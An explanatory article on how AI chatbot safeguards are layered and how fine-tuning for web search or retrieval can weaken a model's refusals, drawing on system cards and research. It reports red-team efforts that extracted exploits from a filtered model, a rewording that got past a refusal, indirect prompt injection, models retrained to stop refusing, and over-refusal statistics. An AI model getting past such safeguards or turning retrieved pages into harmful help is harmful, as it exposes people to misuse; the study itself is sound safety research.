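# How safeguards differ between AI chatbots, and what happens to them when a model is fine-tuned for web search

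## How a chatbot's safeguards are built

The safeguards of an AI chatbot are the training, filters and rules that keep it from giving harmful help. They vary a lot between chatbots. If a user asks two similar-looking chatbots how to secretly track someone's movements, one may decline while the other lists methods. The difference can come from how a company trained the model or from the filters and rules it added around it, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. A company may also have retrained a model to search the web, and the model may have lost some of the protections that a system like ChatGPT has as a result.

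Distinguishing the model from the product helps keep the possible causes apart. The *model* is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers (its parameters) that turns input text into output text. The *product* is what people use, and it combines one or more models with instructions, filters, account rules and often a search engine. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are frontier assistants, meaning products run by the developers of the most capable models.

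Safety scores often cover only the model or only the filters around it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main tests with harmful requests ran on the model alone, without ChatGPT's filters, so ChatGPT users probably face stricter safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two models that anyone can download. OpenAI called it a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models.

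### The layers around the model

A request to a frontier assistant passes through several layers of safeguards before the user gets an answer, and another layer may check the conversation afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) groups them into trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. In practice there are a few more, in roughly the following order.

The first safeguards are account rules, so ChatGPT can answer the same question differently depending on who is logged in. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, which include the account's age, the hours when its owner is active, patterns of use, and the age the user gave. When OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the safer settings, which reduce exposure to things like gore, violent role play and depictions of self-harm.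 Adults given these settings by mistake can have them removed through a selfie check. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announces a separate version of the product with the stricter settings, and users who say they are under 18 or appear to be are placed in it automatically. OpenAI also limits cybersecurity help more tightly for accounts it considers higher-risk.

Next, an input classifier checks the request. This is a type of safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several classifiers can run on Claude at once, each detecting one kind of violation. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's reply by adding instructions the user doesn't see. It stops the reply altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

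Harmful and legitimate requests cover the same topics, which makes classifiers hard to build. Someone who fears that a stalker has hidden a tracker in her car will use much the same words as the stalker. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an input classifier with downloadable weights, starts from a document that sets out both the behavior to block and the uses to allow, such as victim support, journalism and legal discussion.

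The system prompt is text that the company puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Anthropic periodically revises the one in Claude's apps, but according to its *System prompts* page, the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software reaches Claude. Outsiders can seldom read system prompts. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes them for its chat products. For its current models, Anthropic publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Outsiders who test a chatbot with web search therefore usually don't know its instructions.

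The model then writes an answer, and an output classifier may check it. Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" checked requests and answers separately. The newer design in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* checks them together, because an answer may look harmless until it is read with its question. A first check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. False alarms at the first stage are acceptable because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. By Anthropic's own measurements, the first generation added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the newer system refused 0.05% of them during a month of real traffic.

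Monitoring continues after the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. OpenAI says it bans users for serious violations and refers cases to the police when a threat to others looks imminent and credible. Anthropic also condenses many interactions into summaries, to catch abuse that looks harmless in any single interaction. These measures can prevent further harmful answers, but they can't undo one that someone has already read.

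### Safety training

All of those layers sit outside the model. Safety training teaches the model itself to decline or redirect harmful requests, usually in two stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

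Developers get the scores in different ways. Commonly, they have people choose between pairs of answers, then train a second model to predict those choices and use it to do the scoring. In some variants, an AI makes some of the choices. OpenAI has also used rule-based rewards, which break a written policy into clauses and give feedback on each.

For years, OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT to either comply fully with a request or refuse it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* why OpenAI moved away from this approach. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical facts about igniting a material used in fireworks, one worded neutrally and one that sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. It had learned to judge the apparent intent of the request and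 paid too little attention to what its answer would make possible.

In a *refusal*, the model declines to give the harmful help. A flat refusal is one sentence of apology. In a *safe completion*, the model gives whatever help the policy permits. For example, if a user asks how to track someone secretly, the model might decline to describe methods but explain the law on stalking and how two people can agree to share their locations.

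To make example answers of this kind, the team attached the relevant written policy to each request and had a reasoning model consult it before replying. Another model removed the unsafe answers. Training then used the requests without the policy, so the model being trained had to learn the policy rather than look it up. From these examples, the model learns to answer harmless requests directly, give high-level guidance on restricted ones, and refuse those it cannot safely fulfil even in part, with a reason and alternatives.

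The reinforcement learning stage scores each answer with a simple product:

reward = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. With invented numbers, detailed instructions for secret tracking might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare apology might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. The answer about stalking law and agreed location sharing might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. It scores higher on h than the apology because h also counts indirect help, such as good alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

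Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts (where the user's intent is unclear and the answer could be misused). It was about as safe as the other version on the rest, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher than the other version's on a four-point helpfulness scale.

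Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, then compared the two versions on prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's answer more helpful in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the matched pair is fairly clean evidence that a change in safety training can make two chatbots answer the same request differently, even with the same filters.

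OpenAI used the method, which softens the boundary between refusing and answering, in GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead keeps that boundary where it was and adds explanations and alternatives to refusals.

### What later training can undo

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, such as answering medical questions or using a search engine. It changes the same parameters that safety training changed, and none are set aside to protect refusals. Each training step adjusts the parameters to improve the model's score on the new task. If that score doesn't account for harmful requests, training won't correct adjustments that happen to weaken the model's refusals.

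Training for search can use this kind of score. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to search using a standard recipe that gave a reward when the final answer matched the reference answer to a factual question, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The recipe has no term for safety, so a model trained this way gets no reward for declining.

Training a model on harmless questions can weaken its refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) gathers several proposed explanations. One is that safety training shapes only the first few words of an answer and a sparse set of parameters. Another is that the model stays safe only within a region of parameter settings, called a "safe basin", and training for a new task moves it out of that region when the best settings for the task lie elsewhere. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss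 of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an earlier skill while learning a new one. In its tests, attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with about 7 billion parameters, succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labelling and code, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

The format of the data may matter too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews research that found harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tend to damage safety the most. These explanations are compatible, but none of them is a reliable way to predict how much safety a particular model will lose.

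Developers can also avoid this loss, at least in principle. They can mix harmful requests, with rewards for safe answers, into the later training, as Zhan and colleagues did in a second version of their recipe. Or they can teach search and refusal in the same phase, as OpenAI did when it post-trained the gpt-oss models. So a *search-tuned* model, meaning one fine-tuned to query a search engine and answer from the results, may or may not still refuse harmful requests.

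An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Those parameters carry the effects of safety training and of any filtering of the original training text, but the download doesn't include the classifiers, account rules and monitoring that are part of the developer's own service. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous biological material from the training data. It warns in the gpt-oss card that businesses may need to add safeguards to match the system-level protections in OpenAI's own products, and that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Businesses that want a classifier have to install one themselves, such as the downloadable HaloGuard.

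### The search loop

Search changes what the model reads before it answers. In the version Zhan and colleagues describe, the model first receives the user's question and instructions for searching. It writes some reasoning and a query, and the search engine returns passages, which the software adds to the model's input. The model then either writes another query or gives its final answer. A *search agent* is a model that decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Zhan and colleagues compare this with a basic form of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which sends the user's own words to the search engine once and always adds the results to the model's input.

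Safety can fail at several points in this loop. The model may write a harmful query, or a harmless query may return a harmful page. Zhan and colleagues describe a less obvious failure. A model gets a question about a crime and searches for court cases, perhaps to show the user the legal consequences, but the cases contain operational details. Once those details are in the input, the model tends to stay consistent with its sources, and its answer shifts from a warning toward a summary of methods. This mechanism is a proposal, but experiments that give search to an unchanged model mostly find more harmful answers, though the increase varies by model.

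### How researchers score the answers

The basic measure is the *harmful rate*, the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge labels unsafe:

harmful rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests

If a chatbot gives 30 unsafe answers to 200 harmful requests, its harmful rate is 15%. An *LLM judge*, a language model that grades other models' answers, usually decides which answers are unsafe. Zhan and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two downloadable models, to label each answer safe or unsafe and to score the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

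A chatbot that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero, so careful studies also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Counting only refusals can make a chatbot look less safe than it is, because a safe completion may contain no refusal and would be counted as a failure.

Rates of harmful answers are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the prompts and the judges. OpenAI built the main tests in the Astra card around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In Yuan and colleagues' study, automated graders applied OpenAI's policy, while human reviewers used their own judgment. Both favored the safe-completion models overall, but judges who agree on a ranking can still disagree about how many answers were unsafe.

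### One request, four products

Suppose an adult asks how to track a partner's phone without the partner's consent. The replies in this example are invented, and real products differ from it in detail.

| Layer | Frontier assistant | Search product on a frontier model | Search product on a search-tuned open-weight model | Derivative on a private computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age rules | Developer's | Search company's, if any | Search company's, if any | None |
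| Input classifier | Developer's | Possibly the developer's, plus any the search company adds | Only what the search company adds | None, unless the user installs one |
| System prompt | Developer's | Search company's | Search company's | User's own, or none |
| Safety training | Intact | Intact | Present in the starting model, possibly weaker after search training | Anywhere from intact to absent |
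| Output classifier | Developer's | Possibly the developer's, plus any the search company adds | Only what the search company adds | None, unless the user installs one |
| Later monitoring | Developer's | Either company's, or both | Search company's, if any | None |

The frontier assistant has every layer of safeguards, and one company controls them all. Its classifiers may well let this request through, since it is far from the most serious kind. The model then refuses, mainly because of its safety training, and gives the user some advice about consensual location sharing.

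A search company that rents a frontier model through an API gets a model with the same safety training. Some of the developer's other protections may also remain, since OpenAI describes system-level protections for both its API models and its own products. But the search company writes the system prompt and manages the user accounts. Anthropic suggests that such customers consider requiring sign-up, suspend users who repeatedly break the rules, and turn on extra filters. They can also choose to pass along user IDs, which would help Anthropic trace abuse. In this product the model might refuse at once. Or it might first search for stalking cases and then write a summary mostly about the law, with a little more about methods than it would have offered unprompted.

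The third product runs a search-tuned open-weight model on the search company's own servers (Perplexity's Sonar may be a familiar example). The *starting model*, before search training, may have reliably refused this request. After training that rewarded only correct answers, the model may search for the user's exact question and summarize whatever it finds. If the search company included safety examples in that training or put a good classifier in front of the model, the answer could be as careful as the frontier assistant's.

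A model on a private computer runs with only what the user has installed alongside it. A *derivative* is a model made by altering an open-weight model. A derivative altered to write better fiction might still refuse the request, but one altered to stop refusing would answer it, and no company would be able to notice.

If the third product does list ways to track the phone, the starting model may already have been poor at refusing such requests, or the search training may have made it refuse less often. The retrieved pages could also have led the model to give that answer, or the company may have left out a filter that would have caught it. A single answer isn't enough to tell which of these happened. To find out, a researcher has to run the starting model on the same requests with and without search, and then run the search-tuned version under the same instructions and filters.

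## What companies disclose about the safeguards in each product

Outsiders can rarely make that comparison on a commercial product, because they can't switch off its filters or replace its system prompt. The companies can, and they publish some of the results in *system cards*, the safety documents that accompany new models. System cards are good evidence of what a company built and chose to measure, but weaker evidence that a product is safe, because the company usually writes the tests, grades the answers and decides which results to publish.

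### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they share the same weights (parameters) and differ only in the safeguards around them. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organizations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an access program for each field. Members of the life sciences program get safeguards designed for professional research, and the other safeguards stay in place.

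Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages and is modeled on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The first stage is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its words.

On most interfaces, a request blocked by Fable's classifiers goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, so the user may still get an answer, and someone who tested Fable by counting refusals could miss this safeguard. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

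Anthropic lets Fable look for security flaws in source code, which defenders usually have. It blocks Fable from looking for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers do that more often. It also diverts requests for penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) and for writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic admits that the classifiers still block some harmless work.

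Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack these safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It got no complete working exploit from Fable alone, but got four with help from a weaker model. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that tried 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two. These tests covered only cybersecurity, and they used Fable with its filters on, as it is for users.

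### How much the system prompt matters

Anthropic tested ordinary harmful requests differently. It ran prompts from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, both through the API with no system prompt and on claude.ai, its consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's system prompt. The extra classifiers were off in both tests. Anthropic then repeated both tests with harmless requests on sensitive subjects to measure over-refusal.

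| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests, API | Harmless answers to harmful requests, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai, about eleven times lower. It did worst of the four models through the API but nearly tied for best on claude.ai, so a safety ranking of these models depends on which one the tester used. Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate was only slightly higher on claude.ai.

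Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request, then give related practical details in the name of reducing harm. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, and Anthropic deliberately graded them strictly, so the 5.33% doesn't mean that one answer in twenty was dangerous.

If a search company uses a Claude model through the API and writes a system prompt that covers citations and tone but not safety, its product may start closer to the API figure than to the claude.ai one. Anthropic's classifiers might then catch some of the additional harmful responses, but the tests don't measure how many because Anthropic ran them without the classifiers. For the same reason, neither figure is the rate of harmful responses that users experience.

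### Filters compared with training

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, helps with code review and patching but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI planned to give access for advanced work to a small group of testers first and to other approved defenders later.

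Some of these restrictions are in the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to apply the stricter limits for high-risk accounts and under-18s, so the same model can refuse one person and help another before any filter acts.

An earlier OpenAI release, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), gives a rare side-by-side measurement of filters and training. It describes Daybreak, a program for approved security workers. The Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, without the usual cybersecurity filters. The Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further, partly to reduce its refusals.

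OpenAI gave each version a set of advanced cybersecurity requests and measured how many it completed. Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests therefore came from its training rather than its filters, and the additional training used to make GPT-5.6-Cyber removed nearly all of them.

That result supports part of the worry about search-tuned models, because it shows how completely further training can change what a model refuses. But OpenAI was trying to remove these refusals, and companies that train models for search usually aren't. OpenAI also designed the test to show what the extra training had achieved, and didn't say how many requests it included. The published examples are plainly worded, so the test probably understates how much filters help against people who disguise what they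 want.

OpenAI moved much of the protection for GPT-5.6-Cyber to the account rules, which require users to pass identity checks, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorized. It took the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for authorized vulnerability research, according to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. In November 2026, OpenAI offered that model first to a limited number of Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

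### What Sonar was built on

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, launched a version of its in-house model, Sonar, in February 2025. It built that version on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches new ultra-fast AI search model Sonar*. Perplexity said its additional training focused on making answers more accurate and easier to read. In its internal tests, Sonar scored higher than GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on user satisfaction.

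Neither of those aims concerns refusals. The training looks a bit like the method that Zhan and colleagues tested, which rewarded correct answers but not safety. Perplexity may have included safety examples, though, since a launch announcement needn't list everything in the training data. Sonar was also built on Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released only as an instruction-tuned model that already had safety training. A user satisfaction score doesn't measure how much of that safety training remained in Sonar.

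Perplexity has used the name Sonar for several models, so a safety result for one may not hold for another. An earlier version, Sonar Large, used Llama 3.1 70B, and Sonar Huge used the bigger Llama 3.1 405B, according to TestingCatalog's *New Perplexity Pro Sonar Huge model leverages LLAMA 3.1 405b*.

The most recent description of Sonar comes from *Perplexity*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. Its staff tested the product between May and August 2026. They describe Sonar as a model with a Llama-family architecture, fine-tuned for web search, that handles all of Perplexity's standard searches. This description fits Llama 3.3 but also other Llama models, so it is uncertain exactly which model Sonar was based on in late 2026.

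Many Perplexity answers come from models other than Sonar. Subscribers can choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and free users get a small daily allowance of searches for which Perplexity picks the model without showing which one. So even if Sonar has weaker safeguards than a frontier assistant, a subscriber's search that runs on Claude may not have the same weakness.

### A browsing model with its own safety tests

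OpenAI disclosed much more about deep research, a ChatGPT feature it launched in February 2025. Deep research spends several minutes searching the web and then writes a long report. It originally ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained specifically to browse.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training that partly resembles fine-tuning for web search. OpenAI trained the model on research tasks, and another model graded its answers against reference answers or a list of criteria. OpenAI also reused safety data from its earlier o1 model and added safety data about browsing. It then tested the browsing model itself for prohibited content and several risks that come with search.

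One of those risks was privacy, because a model that can search may find scattered facts about a private person and assemble them into a profile, even if each fact was already public. Ordinary refusal tests could miss this, because a model without search may not have a person's address to reveal.

The developer of deep research trained the model on search and safety together and tested the result before a wide release. Other companies may not do the same. Without scores from before the browsing training, readers can't tell whether that training weakened the model's safeguards.

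OpenAI later released ChatGPT agent, which combines deep research with a tool for operating websites, and published a system card for it in July 2025. OpenAI now routinely includes browsing in its main models and tests it there. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of the model. OpenAI has retired an older test called "Search and Function-Calling" because recent models score too well on it.

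A good score on prompt injection means that a malicious page will rarely hijack the model. Zhan and colleagues were worried about a different risk, in which the user asks for harmful help. The page in their example is an ordinary court record, so there may be no hidden instruction for the model to resist.

### When answering is a policy

A chatbot that answers a question its competitors decline isn't necessarily missing a safeguard. For example, on the day of the 2024 US election, *Perplexity bets big on AI search during the election* (Goldman, 2024) compared how several AI search products handled questions about the election.

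Google's Gemini declined to discuss elections and political figures, said that it could make mistakes, and suggested Google Search. ChatGPT Search declined a question about recent polling results and pointed to the Associated Press and Reuters, but it gave Goldman an overview when she asked how the polls were doing in swing states. Perplexity seemed to answer any election question. It also ran an election hub with live data from the Associated Press and ballot information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit.

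Gemini refused the most questions and Perplexity the fewest, but this doesn't show which was safer, because the questions were legitimate and Google's stated concern was accuracy. Perplexity had made a business decision to answer them and used a different safeguard. Its spokesperson told Goldman that the company prioritized a curated set of fact-checked, nonpartisan sources and aimed to use at least seven or eight per election question.

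That protection worked unevenly. Goldman found no errors in the ballot information for her part of New Jersey. But Perplexity supported a list of battleground states with a single source, the *Hindustan Times*, and one answer put Kamala Harris four points ahead in Arizona when most polls had her slightly behind. These are good reasons to question Perplexity's accuracy, but they don't show whether search training weakened Sonar's refusals. ChatGPT's behavior looks more like a faulty safeguard, since rewording the request was enough to get polling data from it.

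A company may treat a refusal as a defect. Perplexity, for example, retrained a Chinese open-weight model to answer politically censored questions and called its version R1 1776.

Published rules make it easier to tell whether a chatbot's answer follows company policy or results from a failed safeguard. OpenAI describes the stricter limits that ChatGPT applies to users under 18 and reports test results in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. Common Sense Media found that Perplexity publishes no policy on safeguards for minors, although its terms allow users as young as 13 with parental consent. If Perplexity gives a 15-year-old an answer meant for adults, an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard failed or the company never intended to have one.

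### Who is responsible after fine-tuning

When one company trains a model and another retrains it, most of the practical responsibility for safeguards passes to the second company. Meta's license for Llama 3.3 allows others to modify the model and build products on it, but provides no warranty. Anyone who uses the model must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits many harmful uses, forbids people to remove safety measures intentionally, and requires them to tell their own users about known dangers. Meta also tells developers in its documentation to add their own safeguards.

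The license doesn't require a company to retest the model's refusals after fine-tuning it. The ban on removing safety measures covers intentional removal, so it may not apply to a company whose search training weakened the refusals by accident. A company that doesn't retest might not know of any danger to disclose.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model usually becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, a fixed threshold applies instead.

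A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Meta trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of Llama 3.3's training compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning for search normally takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company that made an ordinary search-tuned version of Llama 3.3 probably wouldn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model.

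Even above the threshold, the company's duties would cover only the modification and would mostly concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. Under the Act, only providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed to be those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce severe risks. The company would still be responsible for its search product under other parts of the Act and ordinary law, but the rules for model providers probably wouldn't require it to publish how often the model answers harmful requests.

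## Experiments that give search to an unchanged model

Search alone might make a model refuse less often. If so, a search product could give more harmful answers than its underlying model even if the company's training wasn't the cause, and a frontier assistant with search turned on could have the same problem as a search-tuned model.

Zhan and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Amazon tested how search affects unchanged models before they trained any. They used four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, three from the Qwen-2.5 family and Mistral-NeMo-8B. Each model answered the same harmful requests alone, with RAG, and as an agent that could search zero to three times. The search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, not the open web.

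The requests came from three public test sets. The team took 919 from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark and 313 from StrongREJECT, and most of these ask for harmful help directly. Another 500 came from WildTeaming, whose requests are disguised to get past a model's refusals.

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, these were the harmful rates on StrongREJECT, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Alone | Search agent | RAG |
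|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3% | 52.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3% | 27.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 11.4% |

Working as a search agent nearly doubled the harmful rate of Qwen-2.5-7B. Mistral-NeMo-8B, the safest model on its own, went from about 6 unsafe answers to about 35. But letting a model search doesn't always make it less safe. The 14B model did no worse as an agent, and on the 919-request set its harmful rate rose only from 10.5% to 11.8%.

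RAG roughly doubled even the 14B model's harmful rate on both of those sets. A likely reason is that RAG always gives the model retrieved text, while an agent can refuse without searching. This doesn't explain every result, since Mistral-NeMo-8B did slightly better with RAG than as an agent on the 919 requests.

Search made little difference on the disguised requests. Qwen-2.5-7B already gave unsafe answers to 81.7% of them without search, so there were few refusals for search to weaken. As an agent with search, it gave unsafe answers to 83.9%.

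These results are for bare models without product filters. The instructions in all three setups described the model as an assistant for any user instruction and didn't mention safety.

The judge, gpt-oss-20b, also made mistakes. It agreed with Zhan and colleagues on 89.1% of the 192 answers they labeled by hand. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 94.3%, and it put the harmful rate for the Qwen-2.5-7B agent's StrongREJECT answers at 35.4%, compared with 27.3% from gpt-oss-20b. The team used Claude only on the agents, so it's unclear whether it would have found a larger or smaller gap between searching and answering alone.

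### Does the searching cause the harm?

In Zhan and colleagues' court-case example, the model searches for a harmless reason and then repeats the harmful details it finds. To look for signs of this, the team sorted the agents' answers by whether the agent had not searched, had used only safe queries, or had used at least one unsafe query. In the two sets of plain requests, the rate of harmful answers was lowest without a search and highest after an unsafe query. Across all the agents, harmful answers had a correlation of 0.75 with searching, especially with unsafe queries, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

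This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A model may search because it is already inclined to answer the request. Some requests may also be more likely to produce both an unsafe query and an unsafe answer. gpt-oss-20b graded both the queries and the answers, so its biases could have strengthened the correlation.

A better test is to remove the unsafe searches, as Zhan and colleagues did with a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that they had fine-tuned to search. Blocking unsafe queries lowered its StrongREJECT harmful rate from 36.3% to 31.1%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 35.2%. Unless the filters missed a lot, this suggests that unsafe queries and documents didn't cause most of the harm. Apparently, a model can give a harmful answer even after searching safely and reading safe pages.

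### Harmful answers from harmless pages

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, had already found this with a wider range of models. They asked eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5,592 harmful questions. In the RAG setup, they gave each model five Wikipedia paragraphs and told it to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated the answers, and eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe.

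The team then checked whether the retrieved paragraphs were themselves harmful. They counted a set of five as unsafe if Llama Guard 2 and a second model both flagged at least one paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. This table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models:

| Model | Alone | With safe paragraphs | With unsafe paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
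| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe paragraphs were much more dangerous, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate with RAG works out as:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four-fifths of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came after it had read only safe paragraphs, so removing unsafe paragraphs from the search results could have prevented at most the other fifth.

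An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use. In one answer, it turned a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other answers, it added harmful material from its own training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a model treats summarizing sources as a different task from the ones in its safety training, so it doesn't apply the refusals it learned there.

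The size of the effect depends on what counts as unsafe. An and colleagues' categories include tailored financial advice and political campaigning, so many of the unsafe answers may have been fairly mild. The judge is also a weak point, since Llama Guard 4, a later version, agreed with Zhan and colleagues' own labels only 78.1% of the time when they tested it. Because a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both models flagged it, some harmful paragraphs probably ended up in the safe group.

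Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, controlled the documents more carefully. They wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, then tested five open models on 346 of them. Each model answered them with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't include the answer, and with random harmless documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it.

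All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct harmful information 6.4% of the time without documents and 41.3% of the time with documents that contained it. Every model was safer with random documents than with none, so a longer input doesn't weaken refusals by itself.

Documents on the same topic had a much smaller effect than An and colleagues' results suggest. Three models' rates of unsafe answers returned to roughly their original levels or fell below them, and a fourth model's rate rose slightly from a very low level. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. In one case, it responded that the documents didn't contain what the user wanted, then supplied a harmful method from what it had learned in training.

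Zhan and colleagues also tested Qwen-2.5-7B, and two of their other three models belong to the same family. Their results may overstate how much search weakens refusals in models from other families, although Mistral-NeMo-8B also got worse in their tests.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a broader effect. They gave eight models web pages related to harmful requests and graded each page by whether it opposed or enabled the harmful act. Even pages that opposed it, such as those with warnings, raised the models' harmfulness scores by an average of 25% compared with no page. However, half of these models were also from the Qwen-2.5 family, and the prompt included an instruction to base the answer on the page, which may have discouraged the models from refusing.

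Search can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Models in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests often declined when given random documents because the documents lacked the answer, not because the request was harmful. Gemma-7B had low rates in An and colleagues' study for a similar reason. It was bad at finding information in documents, and it refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the text it was given. A model like this might start giving harmful answers once a better search engine found the right page.

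Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that models could refuse harmless questions when harmful text was mixed into the accompanying documents. A search product may therefore refuse a nurse's ordinary question about drug doses because of harmful text on a page it found, yet answer a harmful question that it would have refused without search.

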